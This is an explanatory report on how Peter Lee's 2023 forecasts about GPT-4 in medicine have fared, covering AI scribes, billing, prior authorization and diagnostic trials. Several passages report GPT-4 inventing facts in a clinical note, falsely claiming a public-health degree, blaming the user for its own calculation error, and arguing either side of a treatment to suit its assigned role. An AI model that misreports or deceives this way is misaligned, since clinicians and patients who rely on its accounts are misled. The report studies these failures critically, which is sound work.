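# Peter Lee's forecasts about AI in medicine and how they have turned out

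## What Lee forecast in 2023 and how to judge it

Peter Lee is a computer scientist who was running Microsoft Research when the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language. Microsoft and OpenAI had given Lee access to it months earlier and asked him to find out what it might do for health care and medical research. He published his conclusions that spring in a medical journal and a book. He expected general-purpose AI to relieve clinicians of much of their paperwork, help them with diagnosis and answer patients' questions directly.

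### Lee's position and interests

Lee was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University from 1987 to 2010 and headed its computer science department, according to Microsoft's biography of him. He set up a technology office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, before joining Microsoft in 2010. He is not a physician. To study GPT-4's medical uses, he sought out Isaac Kohane, a pediatric endocrinologist who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School.

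Lee's last post at Microsoft was president of Microsoft Science. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, wrote that the news of his departure came in the week of October 1, 2026. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, reported that he would advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI, on a one-year contract with an option for a second.

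In 2023 Lee's employer, Microsoft, had a strong business interest in the answer to the question it had set him. It had invested in OpenAI, and Lee later recalled that the company was at the time "on the verge of making a big bet" on the technology. He said this in *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a podcast series he began about two years after the book. In 2021 Microsoft had also acquired Nuance Communications, which sells hospitals dictation and documentation software, including an ambient scribe that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Lee acknowledged in the book that Microsoft saw clinical paperwork as a business opportunity. Microsoft could help bring about some of his forecasts by putting GPT-4 into products that hospitals already bought, though its interests don't make the forecasts wrong.

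### The article and the book

The journal article, *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* (Lee, Bubeck and Petro, 2023), appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) on March 30, 2023, and described six months of study. Sébastien Bubeck was a colleague of Lee's at Microsoft Research, and Joseph Petro worked for Nuance. The three wrote that "we admit our bias as employees of the entities that created GPT-4". Kohane, by then Lee's coauthor on the book, was a guest editor of the series in which the article appeared.

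Most of the article's evidence is worked examples that the three ran in December 2022 on a prerelease version of GPT-4 codenamed Davinci3. The model drafted a note of a medical visit but invented the patient's body-mass index. It also answered a question from the US medical licensing exam and advised on a patient with chronic lung disease. The article gives only one overall score, which is that GPT-4 answered more than 90% of licensing-exam questions correctly. OpenAI had not trained the model specially for medicine. Its training data was openly available internet text and included no private patient records.

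Lee, Goldberg and Kohane had more room to speculate in *The AI Revolution in Medicine*. Carey Goldberg is a journalist who has long covered medicine and science. The three divided up the writing, so it matters who wrote what. Lee signed chapters 1 to 3 and left the close examination of GPT-4's diagnostic ability to Kohane in chapter 4. The prologue, which has no byline, is a short story about a hospital doctor who consults GPT-4 on her phone through a working day. She asks about a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing, a letter to an insurer, a cancer trial, and finally her own exercise plan. A note at the top calls the story "pure fiction" but adds that GPT-4 could already do everything in it. Because the note is about GPT-4's abilities at the time, it would be a mistake to count the story among Lee's forecasts.

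The forecasts themselves are these.

| Forecast | Wording in 2023 | Source | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals and patients will use chatbots more and more | "with increasing frequency" | Lee and colleagues, NEJM article | Lee, Bubeck and Petro |
| Care without AI will soon seem inadequate | "may quickly come to feel substandard, limping" | Lee, in *First Contact*, chapter 1 of the book | Lee |
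| AI will cut paperwork | "gives us hope that some of this can be reduced" | Lee and colleagues, book, chapter 2 | Lee; chapter 7 has the title "The Ultimate Paperwork Shredder" |
| AI will help with diagnosis and consultation | "a highly useful and engaging collaborator" | Lee and colleagues, book, chapter 2 | Lee |
| AI will act as a second set of eyes for errors | an "AI verifier" that checks doctor, patient and AI alike | Lee and colleagues, book, chapter 2 | Lee |
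| Later systems will overtake doctors | "approach human capability in medicine and surpass it" | Lee and colleagues, book, chapter 2 | Lee |
| People without a doctor will get medical advice | "available to those who never get to see a doctor" | Lee and colleagues, book, endorsement | Bill Gates |

The forecast about people without a doctor is the easiest to credit to Lee by mistake. Gates, Microsoft's cofounder, made it in an endorsement, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made a similar one in the foreword, where he attributed the hope to Lee and the coauthors. Lee was more modest in his own chapters. He expected most of GPT-4's users to have no medical training, and he showed it putting an exam answer into plain words and explaining an insurer's statement. When he posed as a person with diabetes who was confused by the choice of drugs, GPT-4's answer was to see a doctor.

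### Judging a forecast without a date

None of these forecasts has a date or a percentage. Lee came closest to giving a probability when he called it "inevitable" that later systems would overtake doctors, and when he wrote in chapter 2 that GPT-4 "will almost certainly become an indispensable tool in healthcare". Although the second statement names only GPT-4, a model from 2023, the fair reading includes its successors, because Lee also wrote that stronger systems would soon follow.

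Each forecast contains up to three claims: that AI can do a task (capability), that people use it for that task (uptake), and that care or working life gets better as a result (benefit). Capability can be tested with exams and simulated cases (written or acted cases with no real patient), uptake with surveys and usage records, and benefit ideally with randomized trials. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. A model might draft excellent letters to insurers that no clinic sends, because the software doesn't connect to the clinic's electronic health record, which holds patients' notes, results and orders. A hospital might adopt an ambient scribe and find that its doctors go home no earlier. People can also take up a tool for something it does badly.

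The licensing-exam score shows the limits of capability evidence. One of the questions that Lee and colleagues printed describes a 12-year-old girl with swollen legs and blood in her urine, who had a sore throat a week earlier. It lists her test results and asks which of five further tests is most likely to be abnormal. GPT-4 chose correctly and explained that the signs point to a kidney inflammation that can follow a streptococcal infection. That is impressive, but whoever wrote the question had already done much of a doctor's work. In a clinic, somebody has to think to ask about the sore throat, decide which tests to run, and notice which of the patient's other complaints don't matter. Nearly all of Lee's evidence in 2023 was about capability, whereas most of his forecasts were about uptake and benefit.

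It also matters how surprising a forecast was when Lee made it. If an informed outsider in March 2023 would have given a prediction a 98% chance, its coming true raises the odds that Lee saw something the outsider missed by a factor of at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02. If the outsider would have given it a 20% chance, the factor could be as high as five.

The NEJM forecast of "increasing frequency" belongs near the 98% end. Use of GPT-4 in medicine was close to zero in March 2023, since the model had only just come out and no hospital had adopted it widely. The forecast sets no minimum increase and no deadline, and it isn't limited to clinical work, so a nurse who asks a chatbot to edit an email counts. Altman wrote in the book's foreword that clinicians were probably using GPT-4 already, and that people outside medicine were consulting it about their health. The forecast would have been wrong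 only if use had stayed flat or fallen, and hardly anyone would have expected that when Microsoft and many other companies were building products on such models.

A testable version might have read, "By March 2026, at least half of US physicians in a national survey will say that they use a chatbot every week for clinical decisions or documentation (probability 70%)." The numbers are only illustrative, but this version names a group, a kind of use, a threshold and a deadline, so readers could tell if it turned out to be false. A forecast about benefit would also need a comparison, for instance that doctors randomly assigned the tool will spend half an hour less on documentation each day than colleagues without it.

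The "substandard, limping" forecast is bolder and also harder to judge. Lee said only that this "may" happen, "quickly" could mean two years or ten, and he didn't specify who would feel this way. One could still ask clinicians who have used such a tool for a year whether they would willingly work without it. Even if nearly all said no, that would be evidence about uptake and working life rather than about patients' health, since doctors might hate to lose a tool that had made no difference to their patients.

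### What the skeptics thought

Lee's riskier forecasts in 2023 were about capability, because prominent researchers doubted that a system trained only on text could reason. Lee set out their objections in chapter 3. Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, would call GPT-4 a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability with no grasp of their meaning. The scientist Gary Marcus held that the method behind such models would always fall short without symbolic reasoning and common sense. The linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier chatbot, as "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Lee recalled on the podcast that he too disbelieved OpenAI's claims for GPT-4 at first, and then felt annoyed with colleagues who, he thought, "were being duped".

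In the book, Lee replied by testing GPT-4 on questions from the skeptical literature, and he reported that it got all of them right. But he graded leniently. In one puzzle, John puts a cat in a glass chest and leaves the room, Mark moves the cat to a transparent box, and John comes back. Asked what John thinks, GPT-4 should have answered that he can see the cat in the box. It first said that John would think the cat was still in the chest, and only then that he would notice it in the box. Lee counted this as correct without comment. The example is minor but typical of the evidence behind the forecasts, which came from conversations that the forecasters held and graded themselves.

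Lee ended the chapter by asking whether it matters for medicine if GPT-4 "understands" anything. Perhaps it doesn't if the advice is good. But the skeptics' point still matters in practice, because a system that works by matching patterns may do well on typical cases and fail on a patient unlike any in its training text. A high exam score does little to rule out such failures.

### The warnings that came with the forecasts

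Lee worried most about hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. He called the problem "well-known but not well understood". A language model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by choosing likely words one after another, and in the same confident tone. When Lee and colleagues asked Davinci3 how it knew so much about the diabetes drug metformin, it said it had a master's degree in public health and a family history of diabetes. When challenged on the degree, it said it had been "just messing around" and had looked the facts up on Google. The version that OpenAI released in March 2023 no longer made this mistake, but Lee warned that it made others.

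In chapter 3, Lee reproduced an exchange of Kohane's that comes closer to clinical work. Kohane gave GPT-4 ten days of figures for a patient's salt intake and blood pressure and asked how strongly the two were correlated. It answered 0.88, but the correct figure was 0.97. When Kohane questioned this, GPT-4 suggested that he might have entered the data wrongly. It corrected the number only after he pasted in the output of a statistics program, and its explanation that it had forgotten to square a term may also have been invented. Lee advised users to be especially careful when GPT-4 insists that they are mistaken. He gave no similar warning about the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

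Both publications therefore told readers to verify what GPT-4 wrote. Lee thought GPT-4 could do part of the checking itself, preferably in a new session, because it was worse at finding errors in a conversation it was still part of. But he insisted that a human would always have to review the result. People also miss errors. In the review copy of the book, the cancer patient in the prologue has myeloma, a blood cancer, but GPT-4 recommends a trial based on results in melanoma, a skin cancer, and none of the characters notices.

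Developers could define in advance where earlier medical AI was safe to use because they had built it for single tasks, such as reading one type of scan. But Lee and colleagues admitted in the NEJM article that nobody had worked out what counts as acceptable performance for a general-purpose system, or how much time its users would have to spend checking facts. Much of the paperwork forecast depends on that checking time, since a doctor who must compare every line of a drafted note with what was said in the room may save very little time.

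## Notes, messages and insurance forms

Lee's paperwork forecast was more concrete than his others, because he and his colleagues described the steps in the NEJM article. If the patient agreed, GPT-4 would listen to the visit, much as a smart speaker does. When the clinician asked, it would write the note in a standard format, and it could add billing codes. It could also draft orders for tests and prescriptions, summarize the visit, and extract the information an insurer needs for prior authorization, the approval a clinic must get before giving certain treatments. The clinician would check the results.

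### Checking the draft

Lee and two colleagues tested GPT-4's note-writing on the transcript of a visit by a 20-year-old college runner with anorexia. The clinician had her step backwards onto the scale so that she couldn't see her weight, and nobody said the number aloud. GPT-4's note nevertheless gave her body-mass index as 14.8. They then pasted the transcript and the note into a new session and asked GPT-4 which facts in the note were missing from the transcript. It listed the body-mass index and some vague wording about malnutrition, heart complications and blood tests.

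They presented this as a success, and it partly was. But GPT-4 treated the index as if somebody had calculated it from real measurements, and suggested only that the note say so. It also missed a worse invention, the note's claim that the clinician had discussed possible hospitalization with the patient and her mother. The transcript contains no such discussion, and it ends with the clinician proposing to bring the mother in. Another doctor who read the note might assume that the family had already had that conversation.

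The clinician then supplied a weight of 87 pounds. GPT-4 kept the body mass index of 14.8 and presented it as the calculated result, although 87 pounds at 5 feet 5 inches gives about 14.5. It also wrote that the blood tests were to assess "her anemia", which nobody had mentioned. The public version of GPT-4 no longer made up the index. Still, the example suggests that a second AI session is useful for checking a note but is a poor substitute for review by a clinician who was at the visit.

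Commercial scribes make mistakes too. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) typically said that two such products "occasionally" made clinically significant errors. The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. There was one mild safety event in two months.

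A survey like this can't count the errors that physicians overlooked, which are the dangerous ones. Brady (2026) reported in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that mistakes in AI-written notes can be hard to detect and may lead to medical errors and lawsuits. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found few independent studies of accuracy. Its *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) adds that some products may not store the recording or transcript, in which case a hospital can't compare the note with what people said.

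In his 2025 conversation with Lee, Kohane guessed that doctors in trials check their notes very carefully because they know researchers are watching, and that they check less in everyday use. If he is right, trials understate both the time scribes save and the number of errors that get into patients' records.

### How much time scribes save

The UCLA trial is the most direct test of Lee's forecast, because one of the two products it tested was Microsoft's own DAX Copilot, which came from Nuance. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use DAX, use its competitor Nabla, or work as usual. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Physicians with Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla's advantage was about 23 seconds a note. The researchers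 estimated it at 9.5%.

Physicians with DAX saved 1.7% compared with the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't show that Nabla is the better product, because the results are compatible with a saving of up to 9.4% for DAX and as little as 1.8% for Nabla. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which lowers the average saving for both.

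The results on burnout are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Both groups with scribes scored about 7% better than the control group on a burnout survey, and the DAX users improved as much as the Nabla users despite having saved hardly any time. Perhaps scribes help in some other way, such as by letting doctors look at the patient instead of the screen. Or physicians who knew they had a new tool, and hoped it would work, may have given more positive answers.

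A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin found larger savings. The trial randomly assigned its 66 clinicians to receive a scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Burnout fell by 20% in the 24-week study, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Clinicians spent 21 fewer minutes on notes and 30 fewer minutes working outside office hours. Professional fulfillment did not rise significantly. The saving on notes is per day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. By comparison, saving 23 seconds a note comes to less than eight minutes a day for a UCLA physician who sees 20 patients.

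The best evidence on ordinary use comes from a much larger study that was not randomized. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (April 2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic medical centers, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. At four of the centers clinicians could choose whether to have one, and those who volunteered may have had the most to gain. The researchers therefore compared changes in each group's working time rather than total time worked.

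Getting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, a reduction of about 10%. Total time in the electronic health record fell by only 13 minutes, and work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on documentation, but only 32% of those who had a scribe used it that often.

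Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that savings of this size were unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout that other researchers had found. Some of those earlier findings were weak. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported that burnout at six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but this was a simple before-and-after comparison. The two randomized trials point in the same direction, so at least part of the effect is probably real.

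Scribes do far better in simulations. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 36% of a simulated primary care visit without a scribe and 11% with one. But clinicians also had to review and edit the scribe's draft, and the visits as a whole did not get significantly shorter. Lee and his coauthors asked in 2023 how much time users would spend on checking, and it seems to use up some of the time scribes save.

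### Who uses scribes and who pays for them

GAO cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians who use AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. That is solid growth, but it doesn't quite fit Kohane's remark in 2025 that he had never seen a technology adopted faster. He may have been thinking of large health systems like Wisconsin's, which went from 66 scribe licenses to more than 600 after its trial. Small practices and poorer hospitals may not be able to afford the tools.

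Lee himself called the scribe forecast "not a hugely risky prediction", which is fair. Many clinics already employed human scribes, and some companies had people in India listen to visits by phone, so it took little imagination to see software doing the same job. He therefore deserves only modest credit for being right.

Lee wrongly expected that health systems would not spend their own money on scribes, because he thought the tools brought in no extra revenue. Partly for this reason, people at Microsoft disagreed about whether to sell a scribe or just let 50 other companies build them on its cloud. By 2025 Lee conceded, "I've been proven wrong." Billing data from 2026 suggest that scribes may bring in extra revenue, which would help explain why hospitals buy them.

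### Draft replies to patients

Doctors also have to answer many messages from patients. UC San Diego Health worked with Microsoft and the electronic health records company Epic to give clinicians AI-drafted replies, according to its Jacobs Center for Health Innovation. Christopher Longhurst, who directs the center, and his colleagues tested the drafts in a controlled study published in 2024. The drafts were friendlier and more detailed than clinicians' own replies, but clinicians who reviewed them properly did not clearly save time.

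Lee recalled that he and Goldberg found this puzzling. A likely explanation is that many replies are short. A doctor can type "Your results are normal, see you in May" faster than she can read a three-paragraph draft and check it against the record. A visit note is much longer, so a draft saves more typing.

When Lee brought up the result again later in 2025, Goldberg answered that newer studies had shown AI to be very helpful, for example in diagnosis. That may be so, but it has no bearing on how long a reply takes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be using some of the time scribes save them to work through their inboxes, so messages evidently still take a lot of work. The drafts could still be worth having for their tone, since they can help a tired clinician answer an angry patient politely, but Lee had hoped for relief from paperwork.

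### Individual gains and organizational gains

In the large study by Rotenstein and colleagues, clinicians with a scribe saw about half a patient more per week, an increase of 1.7%. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, told Lee in 2025 that, in general, individuals get much more done with AI but their organizations don't capture the gain. Lee had noticed the same thing at Microsoft, where individual programmers were 20% to 30% more productive but a team of 25 was not. The gains began to show only when teams reorganized.

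Kohane gave two reasons to expect this in medicine. First, a doctor who finishes her notes sooner would see it as a defeat if the hospital told her to see more patients. Second, patients' health depends on a chain of people. For example, a heart transplant patient who goes home without blood thinners may have a stroke, however good the surgeon's notes were.

Lee accepted the criticism. He said the book had been "fairly focused or maybe even fixated" on the individual doctor, nurse or patient, and that he had never considered the care team or the health system. He now wondered whether doctors might do better to see fewer patients a day and use AI to coordinate their care, so that each patient needed less time in the system. Goldberg replied that she knew of no sign yet that AI was shortening the time patients spent in care.

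This doesn't refute Lee's forecast about paperwork, since he predicted relief for clinicians rather than more appointments. But half an extra visit a week will do little for a patient who has to wait six months to see a doctor.

### Prior authorization

Insurance forms raise the same problem between clinics and insurers. A clinic that can write a good letter in seconds will save time if the insurer handles requests as before. If the insurer also uses AI, it can query or refuse more requests with little effort, and the clinic can contest more refusals.

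Kohane and his colleagues found that GPT-4 would produce arguments for or against the same treatment depending on the role they gave it. They described a boy who was somewhat short, with low but not absent growth hormone. Giving him growth hormone would cost tens of thousands of dollars a year. When they told GPT-4 to act as a pediatric endocrinologist, it wrote a good argument for the treatment. In a separate session they told it that it worked for the insurer, and it wrote an argument against the treatment. Kohane thought the second argument had the better science.

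The capability Lee described is therefore real, but the burden doesn't seem to have shrunk. In April 2026, Axios reported on a study by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a research group, which concluded that AI had led to more back-and-forth over prior authorization because of "bot wars" between insurers and clinics. Because the study grew out of a workshop with interested parties, it is better evidence that people in the business see the problem than of how large it is.

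### Whether scribes inflate bills

In 2025 Lee described having a growth on his cheek frozen off. The human scribe wrote that the growth had kept him from wearing a COVID mask safely. Nobody had discussed this during the visit, but it allowed the clinic to collect full reimbursement. Lee called it a classic case of upcoding, which means billing for more than the facts justify, and said he strongly suspected that an AI scribe would not have done it. Kohane agreed that this was true "today", but said that most hospitals were losing money and upcoding was routine, so somebody would adjust the AI if it got in the way.

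Billing levels have gone up. US clinics bill office visits at up to five levels, with levels 4 and 5 for the most complex or longest visits. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six large health systems that use AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. At one system, 80% of new patients' visits were billed at those levels by 2024.

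Much of that rise probably had other causes. The analysis has no comparison group of health systems without scribes, and most of the period came before scribes were common. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021. In Trilliant's earlier figures, level 4 visits by established patients in physicians' offices nationwide rose from 38.5% to 45% between 2018 and 2023.

Trilliant Health argues that doctors used to bill too little because their notes were incomplete, and that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy across unrelated companies. The first point is plausible, and diagnostic codes became more accurate with AI-written notes in the Wisconsin trial. The second is weak because, if every vendor knows that hospitals want more revenue, each can tune its product to raise billing without talking to the others.

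Estimates of the extra revenue vary a lot. Rotenstein and colleagues put it at $167 per clinician per month, and half an extra visit a week could account for that without any change in billing levels. But Bruce (2026) wrote in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that one health system in a later Peterson report had gained $1,004 per clinician per month.

The largest cost estimates come from insurers and mostly concern a different product, software that searches hospital records for billable diagnoses. *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reported a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimate that AI-assisted coding had raised its member insurers' costs by $942 million through 2025. About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anemia after bowel surgery, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding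 Tools Helped Add* (2026). A single lab value can support such a diagnosis, and the insurers found no matching change in treatment.

Hospitals reply that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) points to an aging population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. The trend also began before these tools. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* notes that federal inspectors found that Medicare hospital stays at the highest severity level rose by almost 20% between 2014 and 2019. It also reports that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. Clinics that bill honestly now have to do more paperwork to defend their claims.

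Lee's guess may still be right in the narrow sense, since none of these figures shows an AI scribe inventing a reason for treatment, as the human scribe did. But it looks too optimistic as a forecast about billing, and Kohane's warning about incentives has held up better. Auditors could settle much of the dispute by comparing recordings of visits with the codes that clinics billed. AI scribes routinely make these recordings, but GAO found that some products may not keep them.

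## Diagnosis and advice to clinicians

Lee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 "generally provides useful responses" to curbside consults, the informal questions doctors often ask colleagues in the corridor. In their example, a clinician asked about a patient with chronic lung disease who was short of breath. GPT-4 listed the signs of a flare-up and added that heart failure or a clot in the lung can look similar. When the clinician then mentioned fatigue and bluish skin but no phlegm, GPT-4 replied that this could still be a severe flare-up and recommended measuring the patient's oxygen.

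The book's epilogue went further, expressing the hope that humans and AI together could achieve what neither could alone. In diagnosis, that would mean a doctor with AI gets more cases right than either does separately. Even if the AI gives good advice, the doctor still has to ask the right question and recognize a good answer.

### Early answers to doctors' questions

The day after the NEJM article came out, Stanford researchers published a test of the curbside consult, *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (Stanford HAI, 2023). They put 64 questions from patient care at Stanford to GPT-4, and twelve clinicians compared its answers with those of an expert consultation service. The clinicians considered 93% of GPT-4's answers safe but found that only 41% agreed with the service's. They couldn't assess 29%, and the remaining 30% or so disagreed. GPT-4 also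 gave noticeably different answers when the researchers repeated a question on another day.

The 41% makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, because the service had found its answers by analyzing hospital records that GPT-4 couldn't see. One question was whether patients' blood sugar peaks higher after ibuprofen than after acetaminophen. Few doctors could answer that from memory either. Millenson (2023) also pointed out that two of the researchers had cofounded a company that sells answers based on patient records. Still, the Stanford team counted successes and failures, whereas Lee and colleagues offered only examples.

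Lee and his coauthors wondered whether medicine would eventually need specially trained models. So far, general models are doing well without special training. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on every test. On realistic health care conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 88% and OpenEvidence 63%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The general models also did better on questions from practicing physicians.

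### Doctors with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested the idea that doctors and AI would do best together. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use GPT-4 or only their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases, which were adapted from real patients and had never been public.

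For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the likeliest, and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each part. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 themselves, with a prompt they had refined, and it scored 92%.

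Bubeck, who had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, described such a study on Lee's podcast in 2025. He said that doctors alone had an accuracy of about 75%, ChatGPT alone 90%, and doctors with ChatGPT 80%. He was probably rounding figures from the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with ChatGPT scored two points higher than those without it, not five. The scores also measured the quality of the written reasoning, of which the correct diagnosis was only one part, and the doctors without ChatGPT could use Google.

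Lee found it odd that doctors using AI did worse than the AI alone. Kohane attributed this to the great mental effort needed to give a model the right context. That fits the trial, since more than half of the physicians had never used such a model or used one less than once a month. Those with more experience using these models seemed to gain more from GPT-4, but the groups were too small to tell.

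The scoring may explain part of the gap too. A model can fill in every box of a form within seconds, whereas a doctor with about nine minutes per case may leave out findings she has considered. As with the licensing exam, the people who wrote the cases had also already done part of a doctor's work. The 92% therefore suggests that these physicians left a lot of good advice unused, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 would have outperformed them in a clinic.

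### Better designs and wrong advice

Later trials were more favorable to Lee's forecast. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a randomized trial in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions as they received information about each case in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which is a lot in a 15-minute appointment.

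*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial from 2025, tested a different way for doctors and AI to work together. The clinician and a customized GPT-4 first assessed the case separately. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that worked with it.

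So a better design can help doctors, but these trials don't show that a doctor using the AI does better than the AI alone. To do better, the doctor has to correct more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce by overruling its correct answers. If the AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a doctor corrects three of its ten mistakes but rejects five of its correct answers, the doctor gets 88 right.

Doctors also accept bad advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of physicians trained to use AI. The researchers planted mistakes in the AI's advice on half of the cases for one group, which scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the group that received unaltered advice. Both groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors with a partly wrong AI do worse than doctors with none. But it suggests that telling doctors to check the answers, Lee's main safeguard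 in 2023, is not very reliable even after training.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In most of these tests the AI received a finished case summary. Microsoft tried to make the task more like a doctor's work with its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which starts with a few lines about a patient. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system decides what to ask about the patient's history and what to look for in the physical exam, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as the results come in. A second AI model holds the full case and reveals a finding only on request.

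MAI-DxO is a set of instructions for running a language model, and it works with models from different companies. The model plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. Lee said in 2025 that one of these doctors acts as devil's advocate and keeps questioning the others.

According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. The study appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026.

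The gap was even larger in the preprint of July 2025. Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) reports that the AI solved up to 85.5% of 304 cases, compared with an average of 20% for 21 physicians. Those physicians were not allowed to look anything up. Physicians in the *Science* study had reference materials, which probably explains much of their higher score. The AI was about four times as accurate as the physicians in the preprint and a little over twice as accurate in the *Science* study, though its own score hardly changed.

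The cost savings also need careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs* reported savings of nearly 70% in the preprint, compared with OpenAI's o3 model, which ordered a great many tests when working without MAI-DxO. Compared with the physicians, MAI-DxO saved about 20%. All the costs were estimates.

The physicians' 47% on typical emergency cases suggests that the setting was still quite artificial. Sánchez cites an estimate that doctors make a diagnostic error in about 5% of outpatient visits. Those visits are mostly easier than emergencies, but emergency doctors are very unlikely to miss half of their diagnoses. In a hospital they can see the patient, call a specialist, or wait to see how an illness develops. They also meet many people who have nothing serious, whereas published puzzles always contain something to find. A system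 that excels at finding rare diseases could still order too many tests for ordinary headaches.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that Microsoft was planning a hospital study. Until that study is done, the benchmark result strongly supports Lee's forecast that later systems would overtake doctors, at least at diagnosing from information that somebody else supplies.

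### Records of real emergency patients

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 was closer to clinical practice. Peter Brodeur and colleagues compared second opinions from AI and from physicians on randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a large Boston hospital, according to Medical Brief. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that they graded the diagnoses at three points between triage and admission.

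According to *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), OpenAI's o1 model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases using the limited information available early on, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians. This is impressive because nobody had cleaned up the records for the test, and because o1 dates from 2024 and newer models are much stronger.

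The hospital had already treated the patients in the study, so the AI's opinion did not affect their care. The physicians it was compared with also worked from the records, without seeing the patients. One expert told Medical Brief that the study "does not demonstrate that AI is safe for routine clinical use".

Other evidence also suggests that results will be weaker on the wards. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere warned that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow tests, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026), which introduces their report. Models did worse when information was missing or when they had to revise an earlier decision, according to Intelligibberish's *Stanford-Harvard Report Finds Clinical AI Isn't Living Up to the Hype* (2026). They were closer to medical students than to experienced physicians at recognizing their own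 uncertainty.

### What doctors use, and on whose authority

Many doctors have started using AI without waiting for better evidence. Lee said in 2025 that most doctors appeared to be using it at least occasionally. Sara Murray, the chief health AI officer at the University of California, San Francisco, told him that she gives ChatGPT complex cases during her hospital rounds and asks what else she should consider. She often found its ideas useful. Lee was pleased by how closely this matched the book's fictional prologue.

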